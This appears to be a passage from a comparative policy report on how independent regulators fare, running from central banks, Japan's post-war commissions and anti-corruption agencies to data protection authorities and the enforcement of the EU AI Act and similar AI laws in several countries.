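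A body can also have more freedom than its statute suggests. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) notes that drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers to intervene, which ministers are supposed to save for unexpected situations. If a country copied such a statute without the habit of restraint, its ministers might intervene routinely.

Researchers measure formal independence by scoring statutes. In *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, Hanretty and Koop (2011) used 22 questions about matters such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal, and who controls the budget and staff. A simple average would treat every answer as equally informative, so they used data on 175 regulators worldwide to build a statistical model that estimates how well each question separates the more protected regulators from the less protected.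 A rule on whether the head may hold another public office was a good guide to the rest of the statute. The source of the regulator's money was a poor guide, though it may still matter a great deal in practice.

Actual independence is harder to measure because outsiders rarely learn when a minister privately pressures an agency, so most researchers look at when agency heads lose their jobs. The turnover rate is the average number of times an agency changes its head per year, so an agency that replaces its head every five years scores 0.2. Political vulnerability is the share of changes of government that are followed by a new agency head within six months.

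Both measures can mislead. An agency head may leave for a better job, or may stay for decades by doing whatever ministers want. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 people in their data who had stayed at least 12 years and found little sign that they had been obedient. One of them, Valfrid Paulsson of Sweden's environmental agency, successfully opposed his government's plan to dam a river. *The independence of regulatory authorities* sensibly argues that statutes shape an agency's autonomy without fully determining it.

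### Central banks in 72 countries

Central banks are the best-known test of whether legal independence works. A government facing an election may want low interest rates, or want the bank to create money to pay its bills, and either can raise inflation. A bank that is free to refuse should keep inflation lower.

Cukierman and colleagues scored the central bank laws of 21 industrial and 51 developing countries from 1950 to 1989. They rated the laws on 16 points, including the governor's appointment and dismissal, the bank's objectives and the limits on its lending to the government, and combined the ratings into an index of legal independence from 0 to 1. In the 1980s West Germany scored 0.69 and Poland 0.10. The typical developing country had almost the same score as the typical industrial one, about a third. But governors in developing countries had much less secure jobs. More than half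 of those countries changed their governor more often than once every five years on average, while no industrial country did.

The next step was to compare these measures with inflation, decade by decade. A few countries had such high inflation that they would have dominated the results, so the paper uses the share of its value that money loses in a year:

D = π / (1 + π)

Here π is the inflation rate. If prices double in a year, π is 1 and money loses half its value, so D is 0.5. The main regressions gave these estimates:

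| | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Change in D for each point on the legal index | −0.06 | +0.01 (no clear link) |
| Change in D for each extra change of governor per year | −0.08 (borderline) | +0.28 |
| Observations (one country in one decade) | 79 | 135 |

In industrial countries, the difference between Norway's legal independence score of 0.17 and Germany's 0.69 corresponds to money losing about three percentage points less of its value each year. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference. Replacing the central bank governor every two years instead of every five was associated with money losing about eight percentage points more of its value each year.

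The borderline figure for turnover in industrial countries depends on Iceland, where central bank governors were very secure in their posts but inflation was high. Japan, by contrast, had one of the weakest central bank laws in the industrial group but low inflation, because the finance ministry, which strongly influenced the bank, was firmly opposed to inflation. The ministry served the same function as an independent bank, at least while it held that view.

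The result for industrial countries came almost entirely from the limits on lending to the government. The rules on appointing and dismissing governors, which take up much of the debate about independence, added nothing significant. For an AI regulator, this suggests that lawmakers should prohibit the interference they fear most, for example by barring ministers from ordering the approval of a model. However, this analogy from monetary policy has not been tested on AI.

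It is also unclear how much governors' job insecurity contributed to inflation in developing countries, since high inflation may itself lead a government to dismiss a governor. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted higher turnover, so each probably makes the other worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* describes a similar objection to such studies, that countries that already want economic stability may be the ones that create independent banks. This could also explain part of the result for industrial countries.

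### Regulators in Western Europe

Hanretty and Koop asked whether a stronger statute gives a regulator more actual independence. They recorded the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, covering seven fields including competition, energy, medicines and food safety. They combined turnover and political vulnerability into one measure of actual independence, with a standard deviation of 0.82.

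A stronger statute did help. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence went with about 0.25 more actual independence. The same increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, went with about 0.56 more. Regulators were also more independent where more parties or institutions had to agree before the government could act against a regulator.

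The paper uses the Greek financial markets regulator to show how much this matters. After the 2004 election, the new government replaced the regulator's entire board, and its former head soon faced prosecution for negligence. To make this regulator as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would need to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator the third-strongest statute in the sample. Greek legislators could pass such a statute in a year, but nobody knows how to make a country more law-abiding that quickly.

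The link between statutes and practice is fragile. Before adjusting for other factors, the study found a correlation of only 0.03 between formal and actual independence, probably in part because the regulators with the strongest statutes tended to be in countries where conditions were otherwise worse. The effect of the statute also became statistically uncertain when the study allowed nine or twelve months, instead of six, between a change of government and a new agency head. According to the study, several other researchers have found no link at all.

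Political dismissals happen even in countries with good courts. In Britain, the Labour government chose not to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, and some observers thought he had refused to open investigations that ministers wanted for political reasons. Declining to renew a contract is legal, which is a good argument for appointing agency heads to a single long term.

Independence is useful only if it helps regulators do better work. In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Hanretty and Koop (2017) examined competition authorities in 30 mostly rich countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work. Together, these studies support writing protections for independence into the statute, especially in countries where officials generally obey the law.

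### American commissions in occupied Japan

Japan had no independent commissions before the Second World War. Its pre-war committees mostly gave advice, and ministries modelled on Germany's ran the administration. During the occupation of 1945 to 1952, American officials encouraged Japan to create dozens of commissions, partly to weaken those ministries. The new commissions included the Fair Trade Commission in 1947, a securities commission in 1948 and the Radio Regulatory Commission in 1950.

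The Radio Regulatory Commission licensed and supervised broadcasters. Under the Government of Japan's *Radio Regulatory Commission Establishment Law* (1950), the prime minister appointed a chairman and six commissioners with the consent of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament. They served six-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party. Politicians, broadcasters and makers of radio equipment could not serve. The prime minister needed the consent of both houses to dismiss a commissioner for incapacity or misconduct, a stronger protection than commissioners of the American FTC had. The commission ran its own executive office but could spend only what the Diet granted.

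Much of this independence came from the Americans. The first bill would have made a cabinet minister the chairman and let the cabinet overturn the commission's decisions, according to Kimizuka's history of Japan's commissions, *日本における独立行政機関（委員会）の展開* (君塚, 2022). The occupation headquarters had to write to Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida to get this changed.

Yoshida's government began planning to undo some of the reforms before the occupation ended. In May 1951, within weeks of General MacArthur's dismissal as its commander, Yoshida set up a committee to review them. The committee recommended keeping commissions that decided disputes about people's rights and, in principle, abolishing those that actively pursued policy, on the grounds that they were inefficient and blurred responsibility. The occupation formally ended in April 1952. On 31 July the Diet abolished the Radio Regulatory Commission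 and gave its work to the posts ministry. An advisory council took over hearing complaints against licensing decisions. The limits on dismissing commissioners did not protect them, since the Diet could abolish their jobs with an ordinary law.

The Fair Trade Commission was also cut, from a chairman and six members to a chairman and four. It survived largely because much of its work resembled a court's, with hearings about whether particular companies had broken the competition law. The radio commission held hearings too, so this doesn't fully explain the difference. Ministries had controlled broadcasting before the war and were ready to take it back, which probably also mattered. Licences were also valuable to politicians. In 1957 the posts minister, Kakuei Tanaka, approved dozens of television stations at once.

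Many Japanese officials and legal scholars sincerely disliked commissions. Like Kahn-Freund on British labour law, they objected to taking policy decisions away from ministers who answered to parliament. Kimizuka describes a securities commission chairman who failed to calm speculation in a glass company's shares and went to the finance minister for help. Ministers could be blamed for such problems without having the power to solve them.

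The history of local government supports that objection. Many local commissions survived, including those for elections and labour disputes. Japanese governors and mayors win their own elections and do not depend on a local parliamentary majority, which makes local government closer to the American system. People therefore had fewer constitutional doubts about dividing local power among several bodies. Political structure was not the only reason the commissions survived, because the ministries also found them useful for carrying out national policy.

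The surviving Fair Trade Commission was a fairly weak regulator at first. The Diet loosened the competition law in 1953 by allowing some kinds of cartel, and the commission enforced the remaining rules lightly for many years before becoming much more active.

It is unclear whether Japanese broadcasting would have been better off with the radio commission. In *Broadcasting and the Administrative Process in Japan and the United States*, Weinberg (1991) found that the posts ministry favoured coalitions of powerful and well-connected applicants and protected them from competition. But the American original, the Federal Communications Commission, also had a poor record. Weinberg quotes a 1960 report that it had "drifted, vacillated and stalled in almost every major area".

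Wollnik (2026) argues in *Nothing New?* that the occupation's reorganisation of the communications ministry had effects that outlasted the commission's abolition in 1952. Japan has also returned to the commission model when it saw a need for it, creating the independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012 after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Nobody imposed that reform from outside, and the public had an obvious reason to want a regulator separate from the ministry promoting nuclear power.

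### Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission and its imitators

In June 1973 Peter Godber, a senior British police officer in Hong Kong, used his police pass to get through the airport and flee the colony while colleagues were investigating how he had acquired more than HK$4 million. The governor, Murray MacLehose, concluded that the public would never trust the police to investigate themselves, and in 1974 he set up the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC). One department investigates corruption, another advises organisations on preventing it, and a third educates the public. Godber was brought back from Britain and imprisoned, which showed people that reporting corruption was worthwhile.

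"Independent" in the ICAC's name means independent of the police and the rest of the civil service. Its statute puts the commissioner under the orders and control of the governor, now the chief executive, who also sets the commissioner's terms of service. This is weak formal independence by the measures researchers use for regulators. A separate official, now the secretary for justice, decides whether to prosecute.

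The commission still depended on the governor's support. In 1977 police officers protested against its investigations and some attacked its offices. MacLehose gave way and announced an amnesty for most offences committed before that year. The commission survived and pursued newer cases.

*Anti-Corruption Agencies in Four Asian Countries*, a 2007 article by the political scientist Jon Quah, compares the ICAC with agencies in Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. He judged the ICAC and Singapore's agency much more effective than the other two and attributed this to political will, meaning leaders' readiness to give an agency the powers, staff and money it needs and to let it pursue important people. The last row of the table gives each place's score on Transparency International's 2006 index of perceived corruption, where 10 is the cleanest.

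| | Hong Kong | Singapore | South Korea | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency began | 1974 | 1952 | 2002 | 1999 |
| Position | Under the chief executive | Under the prime minister | Under the president | Independent under the constitution |
| Could investigate suspects itself | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main legal tradition | Common law | Common law | Civil law | Civil law |
| Perceived corruption score, 2006 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

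The South Korean agency had to pass complaints to prosecutors or other bodies. Thailand's commission had strong formal protection, and in 2000 it accused Thaksin Shinawatra, soon to be prime minister, of concealing assets. The Constitutional Court cleared him by eight votes to seven. In 2005 a court convicted the commissioners then in office of unlawfully raising their own pay, and the commission had no working members for more than a year.

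Resources also differed. The ICAC had about 1,200 staff for roughly seven million people, while Singapore's bureau had fewer than 100. An agency therefore does not always need a large staff.

Four cases are too few to show why two agencies succeeded and the others did not. The successful agencies were both in rich, compact cities with common-law courts, and had decades to build a reputation. Political will is also hard to use as an explanation, because people are tempted to infer it from success. Quah partly avoids this problem by looking at budgets and legal powers, but a government might give an agency plenty of both and still protect its friends.

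Studies of more countries give less support for simply creating an agency. In a 2011 report for Norway's aid agency, Alina Mungiu-Pippidi and her colleagues found that countries that set up a special anti-corruption agency made no more progress against corruption than countries that did not. In a 2010 article covering 78 countries, Anne van Aaken, Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt found less corruption where prosecutors were independent in practice. Both studies rely on broad measures of corruption. A country may also create an agency because corruption is getting worse, which would hide some of the agency's benefits.

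### Political will or legal tradition?

Hong Kong can be compared before and after 1974 under the same legal tradition, which Quah's four cases do not allow. Before 1974, the colony had common-law courts and anti-bribery legislation, and the police had their own anti-corruption branch. The anti-corruption organisation and the governor's support for it then changed. Other things changed as well, but legal tradition alone clearly was not enough to control corruption.

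Indonesia shows that an independent commission can work in a country with a civil-law background. Its Corruption Eradication Commission, created by a 2002 law, could investigate and prosecute cases itself. For years it won almost all of them, including cases against ministers, members of parliament and a relative by marriage of the president. In 2019, with the country's legal tradition unchanged, parliament weakened the commission by making its employees civil servants and placing it under a supervisory board, despite large student protests.

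Common-law countries have produced both strong and weak copies. New South Wales set up its own ICAC in 1988. Four years later, the commission found that Nick Greiner, the premier who had created it, had acted corruptly. He resigned, although a court then ruled that the commission had exceeded its powers in making the finding. In Kenya, judges shut down the anti-corruption authority in 2000 because they thought the constitution reserved its power to prosecute for the attorney general.

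Kenya's experience suggests that law still matters when a country copies a commission. The commission has to fit the constitution, and its designers need to know which powers local courts will let it use. Courts can also protect a commission's independence. After South Africa's parliament abolished a special corruption unit that had pursued leading politicians, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2011 that the unit's replacement was not independent enough.

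Political support therefore explains more than the division between common law and civil law, but an agency should not rely on it alone because it can disappear after an election or a scandal. While support is strong, reformers can write specific protections into the statute and win over people who would defend the agency later. They should also consider which politicians the agency might threaten. An AI regulator that answers to the head of government, as Hong Kong's and Singapore's anti-corruption agencies do, could be effective against companies but would be badly placed to stop that leader from misusing AI.

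### The United States changes its own model

In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the rule that FTC commissioners could be removed only on those three grounds.

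On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for how officials use it, so the president must be able to dismiss those officials at will. The 1935 judges had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as mostly like that of a court or a legislature. Roberts replied that the FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, all of which is executive power, and the Court overruled the 1935 decision.

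Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the dissenters. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her main objections: the Constitution does not mention the removal of such officials, the early evidence is mixed, and Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also criticised the majority for treating the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as a possible exception. The Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center calls that ruling narrow and explains that the administration had not given the governor in the case a chance to argue her side.

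The *Slaughter* ruling directly covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other commissions are now unlikely to survive. These commissions include the National Labor Relations Board, which Kahn-Freund used to explain why American commissions might not suit Britain. Sotomayor thought the ruling would also upset the structure of the agencies that regulate communications and securities (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics fear for the federal energy and nuclear commissions.

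The majority's argument resembles the one Yoshida's advisers used against commissions in 1951. They wanted policy controlled by ministers who answered to the Diet, much as Roberts wanted it controlled by officials who answered to the president. Kahn-Freund had assumed that a presidential system could accommodate independent commissions more easily than a parliamentary one. That was true of American law when he was writing, but it depended on a judicial decision that later judges could reverse.

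Japanese law still limits the dismissal of members of the country's Fair Trade Commission, so the commission now has more formal independence than the American one it was modelled on. It may not have more independence in practice, because a president may choose not to dismiss commissioners even when the law allows it. However, Trump had already removed dozens of officials from independent commissions by the time of the ruling.

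Congress could look for functional equivalents. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or requiring more than a simple majority, so that members from the president's party would need support from the other side. Either rule could paralyse the commission. The majority rule would also give little protection if the president could dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty, unless the law based the required majority on all seats, including empty ones.

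If Congress created an AI commission with power to write binding rules and punish companies, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress may protect officials from dismissal if they exercise no executive power, so a commission that only tested models and published its findings might have a better chance of staying independent. Congress may therefore have to give up enforcement powers if it wants a commission that the president cannot control.

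## AI regulators, data protection authorities and copies of the EU AI Act

The American president gained control over independent commissions in 2026, but European Union law bars governments from interfering with data protection authorities. These authorities enforce the rules on how companies and public bodies use personal data. They are the closest precedent for an AI regulator because they apply one technical law to every industry, deal with large foreign technology companies and hear complaints about automated decisions. More than 160 countries have data protection laws, and many took the idea of a separate authority from Europe.

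Some data protection authorities have acted against AI developers. In March 2023, before the EU had passed the AI Act, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

### Ministers and "complete independence"

A 1995 European directive required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Each German state had an authority that supervised private companies, but the state government could check its work and, at least in principle, replace its decisions. The European Commission took Germany to the EU's Court of Justice over this arrangement.

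Germany argued that an authority needed independence only from the companies it supervised. In the German constitutional tradition, ministers answer to parliament for what their officials do, so voters lose control of an official whom no minister can direct. Yoshida's advisers had objected to Japan's commissions on similar grounds. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, thought Germany should win.

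The Court ruled against Germany in March 2010, in *Commission v Germany*. It interpreted "complete" independence as freedom from all outside influence, including a state government's. The Court reasoned that a government might want to protect a company that mattered to the local economy, or might want access to the data. Even if ministers never intervened, an authority's officials might try to guess what ministers wanted. The Court rejected the objection that this independence was undemocratic, because parliament could still choose the head of an authority, define its powers and demand regular reports, and judges could review its decisions.

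The Court's reply is sensible but incomplete, because a report to parliament cannot undo a bad decision and judges usually correct only unlawful ones. German governments kept making the argument, and in 2021 the Court rejected it again in a case about Germany's energy regulator. But the German states reorganised their data protection authorities. A civil-law country strongly attached to ministerial responsibility could therefore accommodate regulators outside the ministries, at least when a binding court ruling required it.

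In 2014 the Court also held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early when it replaced his office with a new authority. Japan's radio commissioners lost their jobs in much the same way in 1952, but they had no outside court to help them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, allows a government to dismiss a member of an authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. It also requires each authority to have its own staff and a separate budget.

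### Authorities in Brazil, Japan, Korea and India

The EU gives other countries a reason to copy this model. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a country whose data protection the European Commission judges adequate, and when making that judgment the Commission must look at whether an independent authority enforces the law there.

Japan used to let each ministry supervise data protection in its own industries. In 2016 it gave that job to a Personal Information Protection Commission, whose design resembles that of the old radio commission. Korea created a commission in 2011 but left most enforcement to ministries, which is partly why its talks with the EU stalled. In 2020 Korea transferred the ministries' powers to the commission. The EU recognised Japan's data protection as adequate in 2019 and Korea's in 2021.

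Brazil's authority had a more difficult start. In 2018 President Michel Temer vetoed the part of the data protection law that created it, arguing that Congress could not set up such a body on its own initiative. He then set one up inside the presidency. Three of its first five directors came from the military. The authority became a separate legal body in 2022, and the government upgraded it to a regulatory agency in 2025.

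| | Brazil | Japan | Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began work | 2020 | 2016 | 2011, with full powers from 2020 | Created by rules of November 2025 |
| Who appoints members | President, with the Senate's approval | Prime minister, with the consent of both houses | President; parties in parliament propose five of the nine | Central government |
| Normal term | Four years | Five years | Three years | Two years, renewable |
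| Early dismissal | After a conviction or disciplinary proceedings | On listed grounds | On listed grounds | On listed grounds, after a hearing |

The rules on dismissal are fairly similar. India's main weakness is that board members who want to stay must ask the government for a new term every two years. The government can also exempt its own agencies from the law. The board is new, so it is too early to judge how it will behave.

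Korea has enforced its data protection law most forcefully. In 2021 its commission fined the maker of the chatbot Lee Luda for training it on people's private messages. In 2022 it fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won for tracking users without proper consent, and in 2025 it fined the phone company SK Telecom almost 135 billion won after a large data breach.

Japan's data protection commission has preferred to give advice, and for its first ten years it had no power to impose administrative fines. It issued its first formal recommendation in 2019, to a company that sold employers predictions of which students would turn down a job offer. In 2023 it warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive data. Brazil's data protection authority imposed its first penalty in 2023, when it fined a small telemarketing company 14,400 reais. A year later it made Meta stop using Brazilians' posts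 to train AI, and let Meta resume only after the company promised changes.

A Japanese company may well change its conduct after a warning, so Korea's large fines do not prove that Korean companies treat data better than Japanese ones. There is also little evidence on how independent the authorities are in practice. Korea's first chair with full powers left about ten months early in 2022, soon after a new president took office, while his successor served a full term that included a change of president. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro chose a former army officer to lead the authority, and the officer kept the post after Bolsonaro lost power. Japan's commission was not tested by a change of governing party in its first decade, because the same party led the government throughout.

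Brazil, Japan and Korea have civil-law systems, and all three have built authorities that act against large companies. India has common-law courts, and the members of its board have the least secure positions of the four. Four countries are too few to prove the point, but they fit the earlier evidence that political choices affect a regulator more than its legal tradition does.

A data protection authority can do a lot about a chatbot that leaks private messages, but it has much less power over a model that helps someone design a weapon without using anyone's personal data.

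### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have given responsibility for AI to existing bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models. They include France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

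Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators in June and July 2026, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, or a subclass such as generative AI, as well as documents that dealt with risks specific to these models. They recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing. They used an AI model to propose many of the classifications and checked them against the original texts, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

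The search produced 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions, which involved 144 public bodies:

| Type of body | Number |
|---|---|
| Ministries and departments | 53 |
| Regulators of particular sectors | 33 |
| Advisory bodies | 21 |
| Data protection authorities | 15 |
| Dedicated AI regulators | 9 |
| Others | 13 |

Governments created 31 of the 144 bodies specifically for AI, and the rest, close to four in five, are older than their role in AI. The figure of nine dedicated regulators overstates the number, because five of the nine are institutes that test AI and cannot enforce anything. Only four of the 31 have enforcement powers. These are the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the UAE, and Kenya's AI commissioner, which exists only in a bill.

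Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own in force. Schwab and colleagues name nine: Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland. The tenth is presumably the UAE, whose only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. The count of ten understates how much binding law applies in Europe, since EU law binds companies in France and Germany directly.

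A country with no binding provision in the study may still have law that affects AI. Japan passed an AI statute in 2025, and Kenya's data protection law covers some automated decisions. The United Kingdom, by contrast, has 12 binding provisions, but they all come from two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Official guidance can also have more force than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the UAE, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. Such guidance may work like binding law, but the evidence comes from a few experts, and the study did not observe how companies behaved.

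Sectoral regulators can act quickly because they already know the companies and have power over them. But their rules usually cover only the harms they were set up to deal with. Companies may not have to report even a serious AI failure if it causes no data breach, service interruption or suspicious payment. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority partly avoided this problem by telling banks and others to report suspicions arising from deepfakes or generative AI.

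Schwab and colleagues suggest that reliance on borrowed institutions may help explain why most duties fall on organisations that use AI rather than on those that build it, and why the bodies able to test models mostly lack the power to act on the results. They offer this as a hypothesis for further research, which seems right because the first pattern has another good explanation. A country without a frontier developer has little power over how companies elsewhere train their models, so it would probably regulate the organisations that use AI even if it created a new agency.

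The study has other limits. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. They also built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well. They recorded each body's legal powers but not whether it had the money or staff to use them.

### Who enforces AI law

The EU, Korea, Japan and China have AI rules in force, while Brazil and Kenya were still considering general AI laws in late 2026.

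| | Main rules and their status | Who enforces or would enforce them | Who can dismiss the people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act of 2024, partly in application | The Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems | The Commission can move the head of the AI Office; national law governs the others |
| Korea | Framework Act, in force since January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | The president can dismiss the minister |
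| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025, in force without penalties | A headquarters made up of the whole cabinet | The lower house can bring down the cabinet |
| China | Separate sets of rules, including measures on generative AI from 2023 | Cyberspace Administration, with other agencies | The Communist Party's leadership |
| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate in 2024 but not by the Chamber | The data protection authority would coordinate other regulators | Nobody, without a conviction or disciplinary proceedings |
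| Kenya | Bill of 2026, which a Senate committee opposes | A new AI commissioner | The president, on a minister's recommendation and on listed grounds |

In the four places where the rules are in force, the central enforcer has much weaker guarantees of independence than EU law requires for a data protection authority. The EU put its most important AI enforcer, the AI Office, inside the Commission, an executive body, 14 years after it had told Germany to keep ministers away from data protection. A Commission official heads the office. The EU AI Act requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not require them to be completely independent.

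One likely reason is that governments want to promote AI as well as regulate it. Korea's science ministry does both. Under the Framework Act, it can fine a company at most 30 million won (roughly €20,000), and it has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The data protection commission's fine on SK Telecom was about 4,500 times that maximum. For now, an AI company in Korea risks a much larger fine from the commission than from the ministry if its mistake involves personal data. Korea may eventually have to separate promotion from regulation, as Japan did for nuclear power.

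China shows that a regulator can be powerful without being independent. The Cyberspace Administration shares its organisation with a Communist Party office. Companies must register many public AI services with it and submit them to a security assessment. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data rules. Like the anti-corruption agencies of Hong Kong and Singapore, it depends on the leadership's support for its strength.

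In June, the president of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies postponed a vote on the country's AI bill until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill was still before the Chamber in early November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). Meanwhile, Brazil's 18 binding provisions come from criminal law and from rules for the courts and for elections, so courts and their governing bodies do much of the enforcement.

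Kenya's bill is more ambitious and would create a new regulator with powers over every industry. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the Public Service Commission would interview candidates for AI commissioner and send three names to the president, who would nominate one for Parliament to approve. The commissioner would serve a five-year term, renewable once, and could inspect systems, demand documents and impose fines.

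The bill calls the office independent, but the minister for information and communications could influence it by presenting its budget to the National Assembly and making the detailed regulations, including the criteria for classifying AI systems by risk. The president could also remove the commissioner, on the minister's recommendation, for serious illegality, gross misconduct, incapacity, bankruptcy or "incompetence". The government might use the incompetence ground against a commissioner who upset it. Oraro, a Kenyan law firm, thinks the clause would protect the commissioner from arbitrary dismissal if the government implemented it well, and asks for a high standard of proof. Kenya's constitution protects the Auditor-General better, because a tribunal must investigate before the president can remove that official.

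Kenya's proposed AI regulator may never be created. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October because it thought the penalties were too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Offenders would have faced fines of up to 5 million shillings and up to two years in prison. Ngugi notes that most Kenyan AI companies are small firms that adapt free software to local needs and have no compliance departments. In December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had advised waiting for a national policy before legislating.

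### The institutions behind the EU AI Act

Kenya's bill would have sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, much as the EU AI Act does. Copying those categories into a statute is easier than copying the institutions that make them work.

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. The Act requires suitable accuracy and good data but gives no exact figures. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. The company can then check its own software against those standards, and it prepares a file of evidence. Some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices, need approval from an outside conformity assessor, whose competence a national authority must first confirm.

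Once the software is on sale, a market surveillance authority can demand the file, test the product and order the company to withdraw it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for the documents. The company can challenge these decisions in court, and national judges can ask the Court of Justice what the Act means.

Europe had used this system for toys, lifts and machinery for decades before applying it to AI. Even so, the standards for high-risk AI were late, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. These are rich countries with experienced product regulators, so a country without such regulators would probably need much more time.

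*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) gives reasons to expect fewer copies of the Act than of the GDPR. Many countries lack the technical and legal experts to apply the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Some legislators want domestic rules for the sake of digital sovereignty. Businesses that find the Act burdensome may lobby against copies elsewhere.

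Almada also examines the "Brussels effect", legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for companies' tendency to follow EU rules worldwide. The effect requires a large European market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who keep buying despite the regulation, and a product that is hard to offer in separate versions. Almada doubts that the EU's rules are strict enough, because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights and other countries could set stricter rules.

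The last condition is the most disputed. Schwab and colleagues describe one view, that a company can sell the same model everywhere and simply prepare more documents for Europe. The opposite view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost too much. Each view could be right about different products. Hiring software may come with more documentation in Paris than in Nairobi, while the developer of a powerful model might give it the same safeguards everywhere.

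CEPA, a think tank in Washington, adds that the Act is hard to understand. It cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who thinks its mixture of product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes produces a "patchwork effect". CEPA also points to the cost of preparing evidence and paying assessors before a product goes on sale. In Britain and Japan, companies can release a product first and watch for problems.

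Technopolis Group, a consultancy, finds that Latin American governments are adopting international AI guidelines faster than they are adapting them, and that many countries in the region have no data protection authority or no data protection law. If one of these countries copied the EU AI Act, its officials would have to apply it before they had any practice with data protection law, which is also difficult to apply. Colombia's copied commercial code suffered from a similar lack of expertise.

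A country with few experts could accept certificates from European assessors, or let its consumer protection agency order dangerous products off the market. This would be cheaper than building every institution itself, but the country would have little influence over what the assessors check, and the certificates would not cover systems that nobody sells in Europe.

### How far the Act has spread

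Legislators have nevertheless borrowed from the Act. Almada cites Colorado's AI law, which American lawyers describe as influenced by the EU, and Brazil's bill, which takes the Act's framework and tries to strengthen its protection of rights. CEPA adds Peru's AI laws, but reports doubts about whether Peru has the oversight to carry them out. Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed AI laws in late 2025 that sort systems by risk. Musthafa and Arundhati, in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders*, also find elements of the Act in the policy documents of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Their study compares legal texts, so it doesn't show how the rules are enforced.

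Many attempts to borrow more of the Act have stalled. Canada's AI bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Colorado's legislature postponed its law before it took effect. In Chile, experts told Schwab and colleagues that the government's bill followed the EU Act closely and that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

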